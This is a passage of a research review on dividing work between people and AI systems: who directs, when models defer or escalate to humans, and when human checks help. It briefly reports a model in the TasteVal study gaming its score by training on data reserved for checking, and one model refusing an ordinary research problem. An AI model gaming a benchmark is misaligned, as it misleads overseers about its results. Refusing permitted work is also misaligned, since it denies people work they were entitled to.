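Hu and colleagues then mixed people and GPT-5 in the same series, assigning each round at random. In the last three rounds, ratings averaged 2.23 when people took three quarters of the rounds, 2.02 when they took half and 1.85 when they took a quarter. The all-human average was about 2.70 and the all-AI average about 1.68. Ratings rose with the share of human rounds, but no mixed group improved from round to round, even when the AI took only a quarter of them. This was presumably because the person who followed the AI had to spend a turn repairing its work.

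Dividing the work by role gave a much better result than dividing it by rounds. These are the average ratings for the last three rounds, some of which follow from the differences that the researchers report:

| Instructor | Selector | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| GPT-5 | Person | 2.27 |
| Person | Nobody (every change kept) | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |

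The pictures were best when people gave the instructions and GPT-5 selected which changes to keep. The difference from when people did the selecting (2.88 versus 2.70) could easily be chance (p = 0.081), so we can't conclude that GPT-5 selects better than people. The experiment suggests that people can hand over the selecting with little or no loss in picture quality. The selecting is still needed, because pictures were clearly worse when every change was accepted.

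An instructor has to notice what is wrong and think of a remedy, whereas a selector only compares two pictures with a third. A bad instruction can spoil the picture, but a selector who wrongly rejects a good change loses one round and keeps the earlier version. GPT-5 was a strict selector, accepting 38% of the changes that people had asked for, while human selectors accepted 66%. It must have rejected some good changes, but it probably blocked more bad ones. When GPT-5 gave the instructions, a human selector raised the average from 1.68 to 2.27.

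A designer can give these two parts of directing to different parties. The results favour keeping a person in the instructor's role, at least with the models of the time. Hu and colleagues also tried two models from November 2025 in both roles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.81 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 2.25, and their scores did not improve or clearly decline over the rounds. Scores differed so much between models released within a few months of each other that there is good reason not to apply any of them to the models of late 2026.

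### An AI that directed better than experts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used nearly the same design with later models and harder tasks, and got the opposite result. The eight tasks were machine learning research problems, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. A "Researcher" decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, but could not write or run the code. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments without knowing whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

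The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the standard. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight problems, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to attempt, but the model was more efficient even at the lower end of the interval. A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's attempt.

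This is strong evidence against any general claim that AI can't direct a long series of steps. Hu and colleagues' results probably differ partly because they used older models. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the efficiency of the leading models on their benchmark has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This implies that models from the time of Hu and colleagues' experiments would have performed well below the experts.

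But the tasks also differ. In *TasteVal*, the Researcher saw a numerical score for each solution it submitted and could keep notes from one experiment to the next. GPT-5 had no score showing whether its last instruction had improved the cat. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how much research judgement AI can take over. They also chose the problems themselves, so the models directed only the search for solutions. Separating the effect of better models from that of better feedback would require running a late-2026 model on the animal pictures or hiding the scores in *TasteVal*.

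A director who works towards a score may also find ways to raise it without doing the task. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for this and checked the flagged cases by hand. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the newest models. The most common violation it did find was training on data that the rules reserved for checking.

### An AI that calls on the person

In *TasteVal* the AI directed another AI. Tang and colleagues tested whether an AI could direct a task together with the person the task was for. They used GPT-4o, a May 2024 model that was already old when the paper appeared. Sixteen participants planned a trip and another 16 outlined a story. Each participant did two 15-minute versions of their task, one with the AI leading and one in an ordinary chat that the participant led. One trip was for two people going from Ithaca to Newark on a $1,200 budget, with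 private accommodation and no driving.

The AI-led version did better on both tasks. Its travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy, compared with 72.7% for the participant-led version (p = 0.003). Its stories scored 68.4 against 58.6 when a language model marked them (p = 0.006), and 20 human raters also preferred them in head-to-head comparisons. Participants reported less mental effort with the AI-led version on both tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant for travel planning.

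Tang and colleagues present the comparison as one of leadership. Both versions used the same model, interface, travel or writing tools and time limit, and in their description the only difference was whether the system could call on the human as a tool. But this one difference brought several others with it, as the prompts in the paper's appendix show:

- The AI-led system had a profile of the participant, based on eight questions about abilities, knowledge, preferences and willingness to delegate.
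- It divided the task into numbered steps and kept a list of which were complete, in progress or waiting for the participant.
- It followed detailed rules of conversation, such as probing for information, challenging ideas, giving encouragement and using the occasional emoji.

The ordinary chat had none of this. A running checklist may well help people stay within a budget and remember the accommodation rule, whoever decides what to do next. The experiment therefore shows that a well-organised assistant beat a plain chat window, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who leads. To do that, the researchers would have needed a third version with the same profile, checklist and manner, in which the participant chose each step.

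They would also have needed to let GPT-4o do the tasks alone, because the argument for AI leadership starts from cases where the AI is stronger than the person, and the study didn't measure whether it was. We also can't tell how much the participants' answers improved the plans. Some participants felt "carried along" by the guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints where users can take back control. A9, the pilot who went along with the computer's route and then said he preferred another, might have used such a checkpoint.

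### When the person creates and the machine asks

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, had a much larger sample and took more care to separate the ways an AI can take part. They asked 486 people in the United Kingdom to think of a new use for a car component, such as a camera or a sensor. The AI was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Participants were assigned at random to one of five conditions:

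- **Model-led.** The participant wrote an idea of up to ten words, and the model rewrote and expanded it.
- **Questions.** The model offered three alternatives based on analogies from other fields. The participant chose one and developed it by answering the model's questions.
- **Suggestions.** The model offered alternatives and then ways to elaborate, and the participant did the rewriting.
- **Free chat.** The participant used the model in any way they liked.
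- **No AI.**

Four innovation specialists from a car manufacturer rated the ideas. Ideas averaged 3.11 when the model led and 2.96 in the questions condition, both significantly higher than the 2.68 for people working without AI. Suggestions and free chat did not significantly improve on working without AI. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the difference between 3.11 and 2.96 could be due to chance.

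The model-led condition had other drawbacks. Its ideas were more alike than those from the questions condition, and participants felt less ownership of them (5.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.71). Participants found the task much less demanding (41 out of 100, compared with 60), probably because they did so little of it. In 90% of a sample of 20 model-led conversations, the participant simply accepted the rewrite.

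Maier and colleagues call the questions condition human-led because the person does most of the creative work. But the machine did much of the directing, since it set the order of the stages and chose the questions. MYCIN did the same, but in this condition the person's answers became the solution. One participant's first idea was to use car cameras for video calls. The model pointed out that the cameras work in low light and infrared, and the participant turned the idea into a security system.

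The free chat gave participants the most freedom to direct, but it did no better than having no AI. Participants also felt less ownership there (4.99) than in the questions condition. So an open-ended tool does not by itself make people good at directing. Woods thought an adviser should help users formulate the problem, and the questions condition seems to have done that.

In a second experiment, 640 people proposed products that could sell to students for less than £40. The model-led and questions conditions again produced better ideas than working without AI. The researchers added a model-led version that proceeded in several stages. Its ideas were about as varied as those from the questions condition, so the sameness in the first experiment may have come more from rewriting an idea in one go than from the model's lead. But participants felt much less ownership of their ideas in the staged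 model-led version than when they answered questions (d = 1.33).

### Whether an AI in charge makes good use of people

If an AI runs the work, it has to determine when a person should act. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving a model and a person one figure each in the same small maze. The pair succeeded when either figure reached the target, but only one figure could move per turn. The model could move its own figure or prompt the person to move, with or without recommending a direction. By changing the starting positions, the researchers could put either partner two steps closer to the target than the other, or both at the same distance.

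Three models from 2026 could solve nearly every maze alone: GPT 5.6 Sol (July), Command A+ (May) and Qwen 3.8 27B (August). When the person was closer, GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen gave the person the first move in 82.5% of games and Command A+ in 77.5%. When the person had no advantage, all three nearly always made the first move themselves. Command R, a 2024 model that solved only 22% of the mazes alone, called on the person more often when the two were equally close than when the person was closer.

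How often an AI involves people is a poor measure of how well it works with them. Command R involved the person often because it allocated moves almost indiscriminately, while the stronger models did so mainly when that helped. None of the four models ever gave the person the first move without recommending a direction. Li and colleagues rightly see this as keeping some control over the decision, but it was also sensible, because the model saw the whole maze and the person saw only the area around their own figure.

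The evidence is limited. The experiment included 480 games, but the human players were four of the paper's authors. The model was always in charge, so the experiment cannot show whether a person would have allocated the moves better. The person's advantage also depended only on position, which the model could infer from the map, whereas a manager at work has to estimate what somebody knows, how busy they are and what they will do with a half-finished draft.

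Current models do poorly on that last point. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including an architect and a music producer, as they used AI agents on problems from their own work. The professionals directed throughout, so the study does not compare human direction with AI direction. They used 66% of the agents' contributions unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. In legal work, they modified 41%.

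The researchers then had several models watch the recordings up to the point where an agent delivered something and predict what the professional would do with it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49 and GPT-6 Astra 0.51, although GPT-6 Astra was tested on only about half of the cases. Always predicting "unchanged" would score 0.27. The models were particularly bad at predicting rejections, and showing them more of the earlier work did not consistently help. An AI manager with this weakness might plan its next steps around a draft that the lawyer is about to reject. It could ask the lawyer first, but it would then have to wait for an answer, and AI leadership was meant to avoid such waits.

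Masters and colleagues found another weakness when they tested GPT-5 as a manager on 20 simulated workflows. The model struggled to reach the goal, respect the constraints and finish quickly at the same time. GPT-5 was more than a year old by December 2026, so the result shows where the difficulty lay but is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | People | AI director and its release | Measure | Result |
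|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 737 across all experiments | GPT-5, August 2025 | Human ratings of likeness | People about 1 point better after 15 rounds |
| Tang and colleagues | 32 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Accuracy of travel plans; story scores | AI-led version better by 14 and 10 points |
| Maier and colleagues | 486 and 640 | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Ratings by specialists and students | Model's rewriting and model's questions both better than no AI |
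| Li and colleagues | 4 | Three 2026 models and one from 2024 | Who got the first move | 2026 models usually chose the closer partner |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 24 experts | Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | Computing needed to match the experts | AI 2.3 times as efficient |

Who holds the goal might explain the differences. Somebody who wants a logo may know what it should look like without being able to describe it fully, which seems to favour that person as director. This can't explain Hu and colleagues' result, however, because GPT-5 could see the original picture as well as the people could. The picture stood in for an idea in somebody's head. With a real idea, the AI would have had less information, and people's advantage might have been even larger unless the AI was good at asking questions. Tang and colleagues' system asked for preferences when it needed them, and participants rated it higher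 for this. Preferences that people can state when asked are therefore a weaker reason for human direction than those they recognise only when they see the result.

Who judges the quality seems to matter more. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the pictures. Averaged over all rounds, human raters scored the human-directed pictures 0.68 points higher, while GPT-5's ratings showed practically no difference. A director that can't tell the work is getting worse has no reason to change its approach. In *TasteVal* and the travel task, a program could check the result, so success did not depend on sharing people's taste.

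Much professional work has no such check, and the experts disagree. Anthropic built a separate benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with one proposal in each pair marked as preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time, even though the designers looked for cases where people agree. For work like this, an AI director has no reliable score to guide its decisions. It is also harder to show that a human director is right, and an organisation may keep people in charge because it has to answer for the choice.

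Both camps talk about relative skill more than any other feature, yet it is the one these experiments measured least. Li and colleagues tested their models alone first, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared theirs with experts on the same problems. Tang and colleagues did neither. Tests also need to measure the skill the job requires. GPT-5 matched people on the first version of a picture but fell behind over the following rounds, so the two would have looked equal in a test of single answers. Anyone deciding whether to put an AI in charge of a long job should have it and their own staff each direct the same worker over many rounds, and have the eventual users judge the results.

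## Letting the machine decide which cases go to a person

Much work arrives as a stream of similar cases, such as insurance claims, X-ray images or customer complaints, and neither the human nor the machine has to direct all of it. The machine can settle some cases and pass the rest to people. It then determines which cases people work on and how many, but people decide how to solve them. Researchers call passing a case on *deferral*, or *escalation* when an AI agent stops mid-task to ask for help.

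### The deferral rule

Let *m* be the probability that the machine's answer to a case is wrong, and *h* the probability that the person's answer would be wrong. Let *E* be the cost of a wrong answer and *T* the cost of the person's time. The machine should pass the case on when

*m* × *E* > *h* × *E* + *T*

Suppose a wrongly decided claim costs an insurer $200. A human assessor gets 5% of claims wrong, and reviewing a claim takes $10 of the assessor's time. The expected cost of passing a claim to the assessor is therefore 0.05 × $200 + $10 = $20. If the machine has a 2% chance of error, its expected cost is $4, and it should keep the claim. If it has a 25% chance, the expected cost is $50, and the claim should go to the assessor. The two options cost the same when the machine's chance of error is 10%. The machine should keep a claim on which it has an 8% chance of error, even though the assessor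 would be more accurate, because the greater accuracy is worth only $6 and the assessor's time costs $10.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) restates the rule by saying that consulting an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. With several experts, the system compares each expert's expected loss plus fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also lets the system buy extra information for the expert, which can make an otherwise poor choice of expert the best.

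The rule also affects how to train the machine. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) includes a setting that makes a model concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong. In Woods's terms, this would be a diverse system, in which the machine contributes something the person lacks.

### When the machine is confidently wrong

In practice, the machine has to estimate *m*. If the insurer begins to receive claims for a new type of home battery, the machine might estimate a 3% chance of error on them when the true figure is 40%. It would then keep the claims because it calculates an expected cost of $6 each, when the true expected cost is $80. A hundred such claims would cost the insurer $8,000 instead of $2,000, and the assessor would have no chance to notice the mistake because the machine never passes those claims on.

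A more cautious threshold would give the assessor a lot of unnecessary work. If the machine referred every claim with an estimated error of more than 2%, the assessor would see the battery claims, but also all the ordinary claims between 2% and 10% that the machine should have kept.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a systematic bias in the machine's estimates, in either direction, raises the expected loss. An overconfident machine keeps too many cases, and an underconfident one wastes people's time. They tested eight language models on records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. Each model made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person.

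To measure caution separately from self-knowledge, the researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was for each type of case. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. An organisation that switched between these two models without testing them could greatly change its staff's workload and its error rate.

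Without the stated accuracy, the models overestimated themselves in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against a true 78%, but by case type its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Because deferral is decided case by case, a model that is well calibrated on average can still defer too often on some types of case and too rarely on others.

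DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the expected costs before deciding. It then made nearly every decision correctly, even on the film data, which they had left out of the training. But when they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up figures and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it to apply the rule to a known error rate, which is much easier than estimating its own. Newer models may estimate their accuracy better, but an organisation can find out only by testing them on its own cases.

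### People and AI as delegators

The best-known evidence for letting the machine delegate is a 2018 experiment reported in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022). Online workers and an image-recognition program classified the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible answers for each. The 449 workers were divided into three groups. The first worked alone. The second could hand any photograph to the program, knowing its overall accuracy but not its answer. In the third, the program kept the photographs for which its confidence was high and delegated the rest to the workers.

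| Arrangement | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegating to AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people working alone, and they did worse than the program would have done alone. When the program delegated, the result was close to the 89.9% that a perfect division of the work would have achieved. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the program alone.

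The program passed a photograph to a person when its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is the deferral rule without the cost of people's time, so a company that pays for that time would want the program to pass on fewer photographs. The researchers also formed the pairs afterwards, from people who had classified all 100 photographs, so the experiment could not show how people would respond to a working day made up entirely of photographs the program had passed on.

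In a second experiment, with 453 workers, people seemed to delegate poorly because they misjudged which photographs they would get right, rather than because they disliked algorithms. Fügener and colleagues advised some of the workers to delegate whenever they were less than certain. Those workers followed the advice willingly, and the share of photographs they delegated rose from 13% to 34%, but their accuracy hardly improved (76.7%, compared with 74.8% without the advice). On easier photographs, people's certainty matched how well people generally did. On difficult ones there was practically no relationship, so people often kept photographs they were about to get wrong. Fügener and colleagues call the missing ability *metaknowledge*, or knowing what you know. In a later experiment, showing people the right answer after every photograph did not improve their delegation.

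The program had this ability, at least for these photographs. On average, it estimated a 76.9% chance of being right, and it classified 77 of the 100 correctly. Its advantage came from that calibration. The result favours giving the sorting to whichever party more accurately estimates its own chance of being right, which a designer has to measure. It does not show that AI in general delegates better than people, since the language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested years later were often poorly calibrated.

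### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The largest real-world test of this arrangement is in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed the second reading. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

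A program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score and, for the riskier mammograms, could switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the image without them. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests.

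| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 29% more detected cancers and 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. Detecting more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some would never have harmed them. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 12% fewer of these in the AI group. The difference could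 be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI-supported method passed because 18% is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, but the trial did not establish that the method reduces interval cancers.

The sorting explains why fewer readings were needed. It may not explain the extra cancers found, because the radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks. To separate the two effects, a trial would need another group in which the AI sorted the mammograms but didn't show the radiologists its scores or marks.

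MASAI was also more cautious than the insurer in the example, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. An earlier report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, covers the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Of the 244 cancers detected, 208 were among mammograms with a score of 10, 30 were among those with scores of 8 or 9, and six were among those with scores of 1 to 7. Finding those six took more than 30,000 readings, or about 5,000 per cancer. At 50 readings an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, that is roughly 100 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer. Applying the deferral rule here means asking whether those hours would prevent more harm if radiologists spent them on other patients.

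Other screening programmes have also reported higher detection with AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it in Germany, and 8.2 and 7.0 in Denmark. These programmes did not assign women at random, and they used AI in different ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging MASAI with two other prospective trials because the trials were designed to answer different questions. In one of those two trials, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, so it served as a second reader instead of sorting cases.

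### When AI agents ask for help

A mammogram is complete when the software scores it, but an AI agent that writes code or places orders may discover halfway through that it needs information only a person can give. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for that information. They put gaps, usually three to five, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task required a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated person questions, but received an answer only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

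Given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to identify missing information and ask for it, it solved 39%, the best result of the four models. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. Its questions covered only 23% of the gaps, and it usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Each model solved less than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

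These pass rates somewhat understate how well the models asked, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of noticing each of four gaps would find all four only 41% of the time. The models also dated from early 2026, and later ones may ask more. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it improved even on a kind of task it had not been trained on. Asking for everything at the start would not be a good substitute, because Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the gaps from the task description alone, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

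*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that, in everyday use, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent had some sense of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions by users. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The agent presumably should have asked for help in some of these cases.

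One person may now supervise several agents, in which case the cost of a question depends on what else is waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for a missing fact, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the fact, and *a* the chance that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

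*pa*(1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup> / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

With *p* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, but after three failures the chance of success on the next search is only 8%, so asking a person then looks much better. An agent with plenty of other work may do well to ask even earlier, because it can continue while the person answers. Uncertainty alone therefore can't determine when to ask.

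Agents also can't work out separately how urgent their questions are, since the best order depends on all the questions in the queue. Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In simulations, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents have accurate estimates of their chances of success, so the savings in a real office could be smaller.

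### What makes the arrangement safe

The first requirement is calibrated confidence, because every version of the rule depends on it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a weaker model that can hand work to a stronger one. It reports that the method's success depends on calibration, and leaves open whether current models are calibrated well enough. An organisation should check calibration separately for each type of case. It also needs to know the outcomes of the cases the machine kept. In MASAI, interval cancers provided this information. An insurer could send assessors a random sample of the claims the machine had settled, including those it was most confident about.

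The types of case also need to stay much the same, though a change is not always disastrous. When Fügener and colleagues blurred their photographs, the program's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, yet delegating to people could still raise it by about nine points. The blurring probably lowered the program's confidence too. The battery claims are more dangerous because the machine's confidence stays high, and tests on familiar claims would not reveal the problem. Updating the machine can have a similar effect even when the cases stay the same. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that they could run new versions of the software on them, and they call for continuous monitoring in any clinic that uses it. In MASAI, a mammogram went to standard double reading if the software failed to produce a score.

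Finally, a person must be able to take a case back from the machine, because people learn things that the machine does not. Among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group, radiologists recalled 440 whose mammograms had scored 9 or less, including 114 because they had reported symptoms such as a lump. A radiologist who saw only the high-risk mammograms could not have recalled these women. With agents, a person takes a case back by interrupting the work. Experienced users of Claude Code were more likely than new users to let it run without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

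Interrupting an agent is useless once it has deleted the file or sent the payment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that agents obtain approval for irreversible actions and for spending above a set limit, however confident they are. This protects against a confidently wrong machine when mistakes are hardest to undo. Reviewing irreversible actions need not create much work. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible.

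## Asking people to check the machine's answers

In most experiments on joint decisions, the machine proposes an answer to every case and a person accepts or overrides it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed. A session with Woods's computer consultant also ends with the person accepting or overriding the machine's answer. Checking every case takes far more of the person's time than deferral does, so the check should prevent enough errors to justify that time.

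### When a check reduces errors

Suppose each case has two possible answers, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". The machine is right with probability *p*. The person overrides its wrong answers with probability *c* and its right answers with probability *w*. With only two options, overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one, and overriding a right answer always gives the wrong one. The final answer is therefore right if the machine is right and the person leaves its answer alone, or if the machine is wrong and the person overrides it. Joint accuracy is

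*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

This is higher than the machine's own accuracy when the person corrects more errors than they add, so (1 − *p*)*c* must be greater than *pw*. Dividing both sides by *w*(1 − *p*) gives the condition

*c*/*w* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is right. If it is right 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, so checking improves accuracy only if the person is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. In 1,000 cases, this machine makes 100 errors. A person who catches half of them and overrides 4% of the 900 right answers corrects 50 errors and adds 36, so joint accuracy is 91.4%. A manager watching this person work would probably not notice if they overrode 8% of the right answers instead, but they would then add 72 errors and joint accuracy would be 87.8%, which is worse than not checking.

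As machines become more accurate, it gets much harder for a person checking their answers to improve the results. At 99% accuracy, the person must be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The checker who caught half of the errors and overrode only 4% of right answers would now correct 50 errors in 10,000 cases and add 396, lowering accuracy from 99% to about 95.5%. To improve accuracy while still catching half of the errors, they could override no more than about one right answer in 200.

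Signal detection theory separates a checker's *sensitivity*, which is how well they can tell wrong answers from right ones, from their *response criterion*, which is how much evidence they need before they override. Being more reluctant to override means using a stricter criterion, which reduces *w* but also reduces *c*. In the standard version of the theory, which assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, this checker would do best with the 99% machine by overriding about 4% of its wrong answers and 0.02% of its right ones, for a gain of fewer than two correct answers in 10,000 cases. With a very accurate machine, a checker needs better sensitivity to make much difference.

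A person who is less accurate than the machine can still improve on it, but only by relying on it selectively. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) includes a model of a clinician who follows the AI with a certain probability and otherwise uses their own judgement. That probability depends on factors such as the clinician's experience, but not on whether the AI is right in a given case. Joint accuracy is then a weighted average of the clinician's accuracy and the AI's, so it can't exceed the better of the two. For the pair to be more accurate than either alone, the person needs some sign of when the machine is wrong, such as a fact about the patient that the machine doesn't have.

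The formula counts all errors equally, which may be a mistake in high-stakes work. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper objected that organisations insist on human checks because they worry about rare failures, which average performance does not capture. If a machine's error does *k* times as much harm as one the person adds, the check is worthwhile when *c*/*w* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*) divided by *k*. The checker who corrected 50 errors and added 396 would be worth having if *k* were about 8 or more, as it might be if the machine's errors were missed cancers and the person's were unnecessary further tests. This holds only if the person catches the machine's more harmful errors at least as often as its others, which an organisation should test instead of assuming.

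Checking the machine's answers also takes the person's time. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a pair can achieve complementarity by a negligible margin, or when both perform poorly alone and slightly less poorly together. They argue that researchers should report the size of the gain and what it took to get it, because a gain that depends on constant monitoring may just shift the burden to the user.

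### An alarm followed by a person

Control rooms and cockpits often use another form of checking, in which an automatic monitor raises an alarm and the operator then checks the data to decide whether something is really wrong. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement with signal detection theory. They treated the monitor and the operator as two detectors that observe the same process through noisy, partly correlated channels. The correlation matters because a faulty sensor, for example, can mislead both, and the operator's agreement is then little evidence that the alarm is correct.

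Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the monitor and operator together. The best setting depends on the operator's workload and on how they respond to alarms.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 of 10,000 readings come from real faults. With a low threshold, a fairly good monitor might catch 95 of the faults and raise about 3,580 false alarms. With a high threshold, it might catch 50 faults and raise 225 false alarms. Its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell faults from normal readings, is the same in both cases, but 2.6% of alarms are real with the low threshold and 18% with the high one.

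An operator with time to investigate every alarm would find 95 faults with the low threshold and 50 with the high one. An operator who can investigate only 300 alarms, and can't tell which are most urgent, would find about 8 faults with the low threshold and still find 50 with the high one. The high threshold is therefore much better for the busy operator, even though it misses half the faults. A reading that causes no alarm has less than a 0.1% chance of being a fault with the low threshold, compared with about 0.5% with the high one.

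Woods concluded from this work that people should treat a machine's output as testimony and weigh it with other evidence. He noted that the value of such testimony falls quickly if the machine is biased for or against reporting an event, even if it is a sensitive detector.

Medical researchers have run into the same problem with AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human second reader checked a first opinion from either AI or another person. Second readers were better at overturning wrong opinions from the AI than from a person, with about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision, but final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%). The AI detected as many cancers as the human first readers but raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold, and better checking did not make up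 for the extra errors. The mammograms included an unusually high share of cancers, so neither accuracy figure applies directly to ordinary screening.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* recommends treating the AI's threshold for calling an eye photograph positive as part of the workflow design. Retina specialists in the study seldom raised false alarms but varied in how many diseased eyes they caught. An AI with a low threshold might complement readers who rarely call a photograph positive, while a higher threshold may suit a clinic that already has too many false alarms.

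### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered the first large body of evidence on Woods's prediction that a person and a machine together would do no better than the machine alone. Their 2024 meta-analysis covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation.

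| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the person is better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

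On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text, could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 effect sizes. However, the difference between these tasks and decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, was significant.

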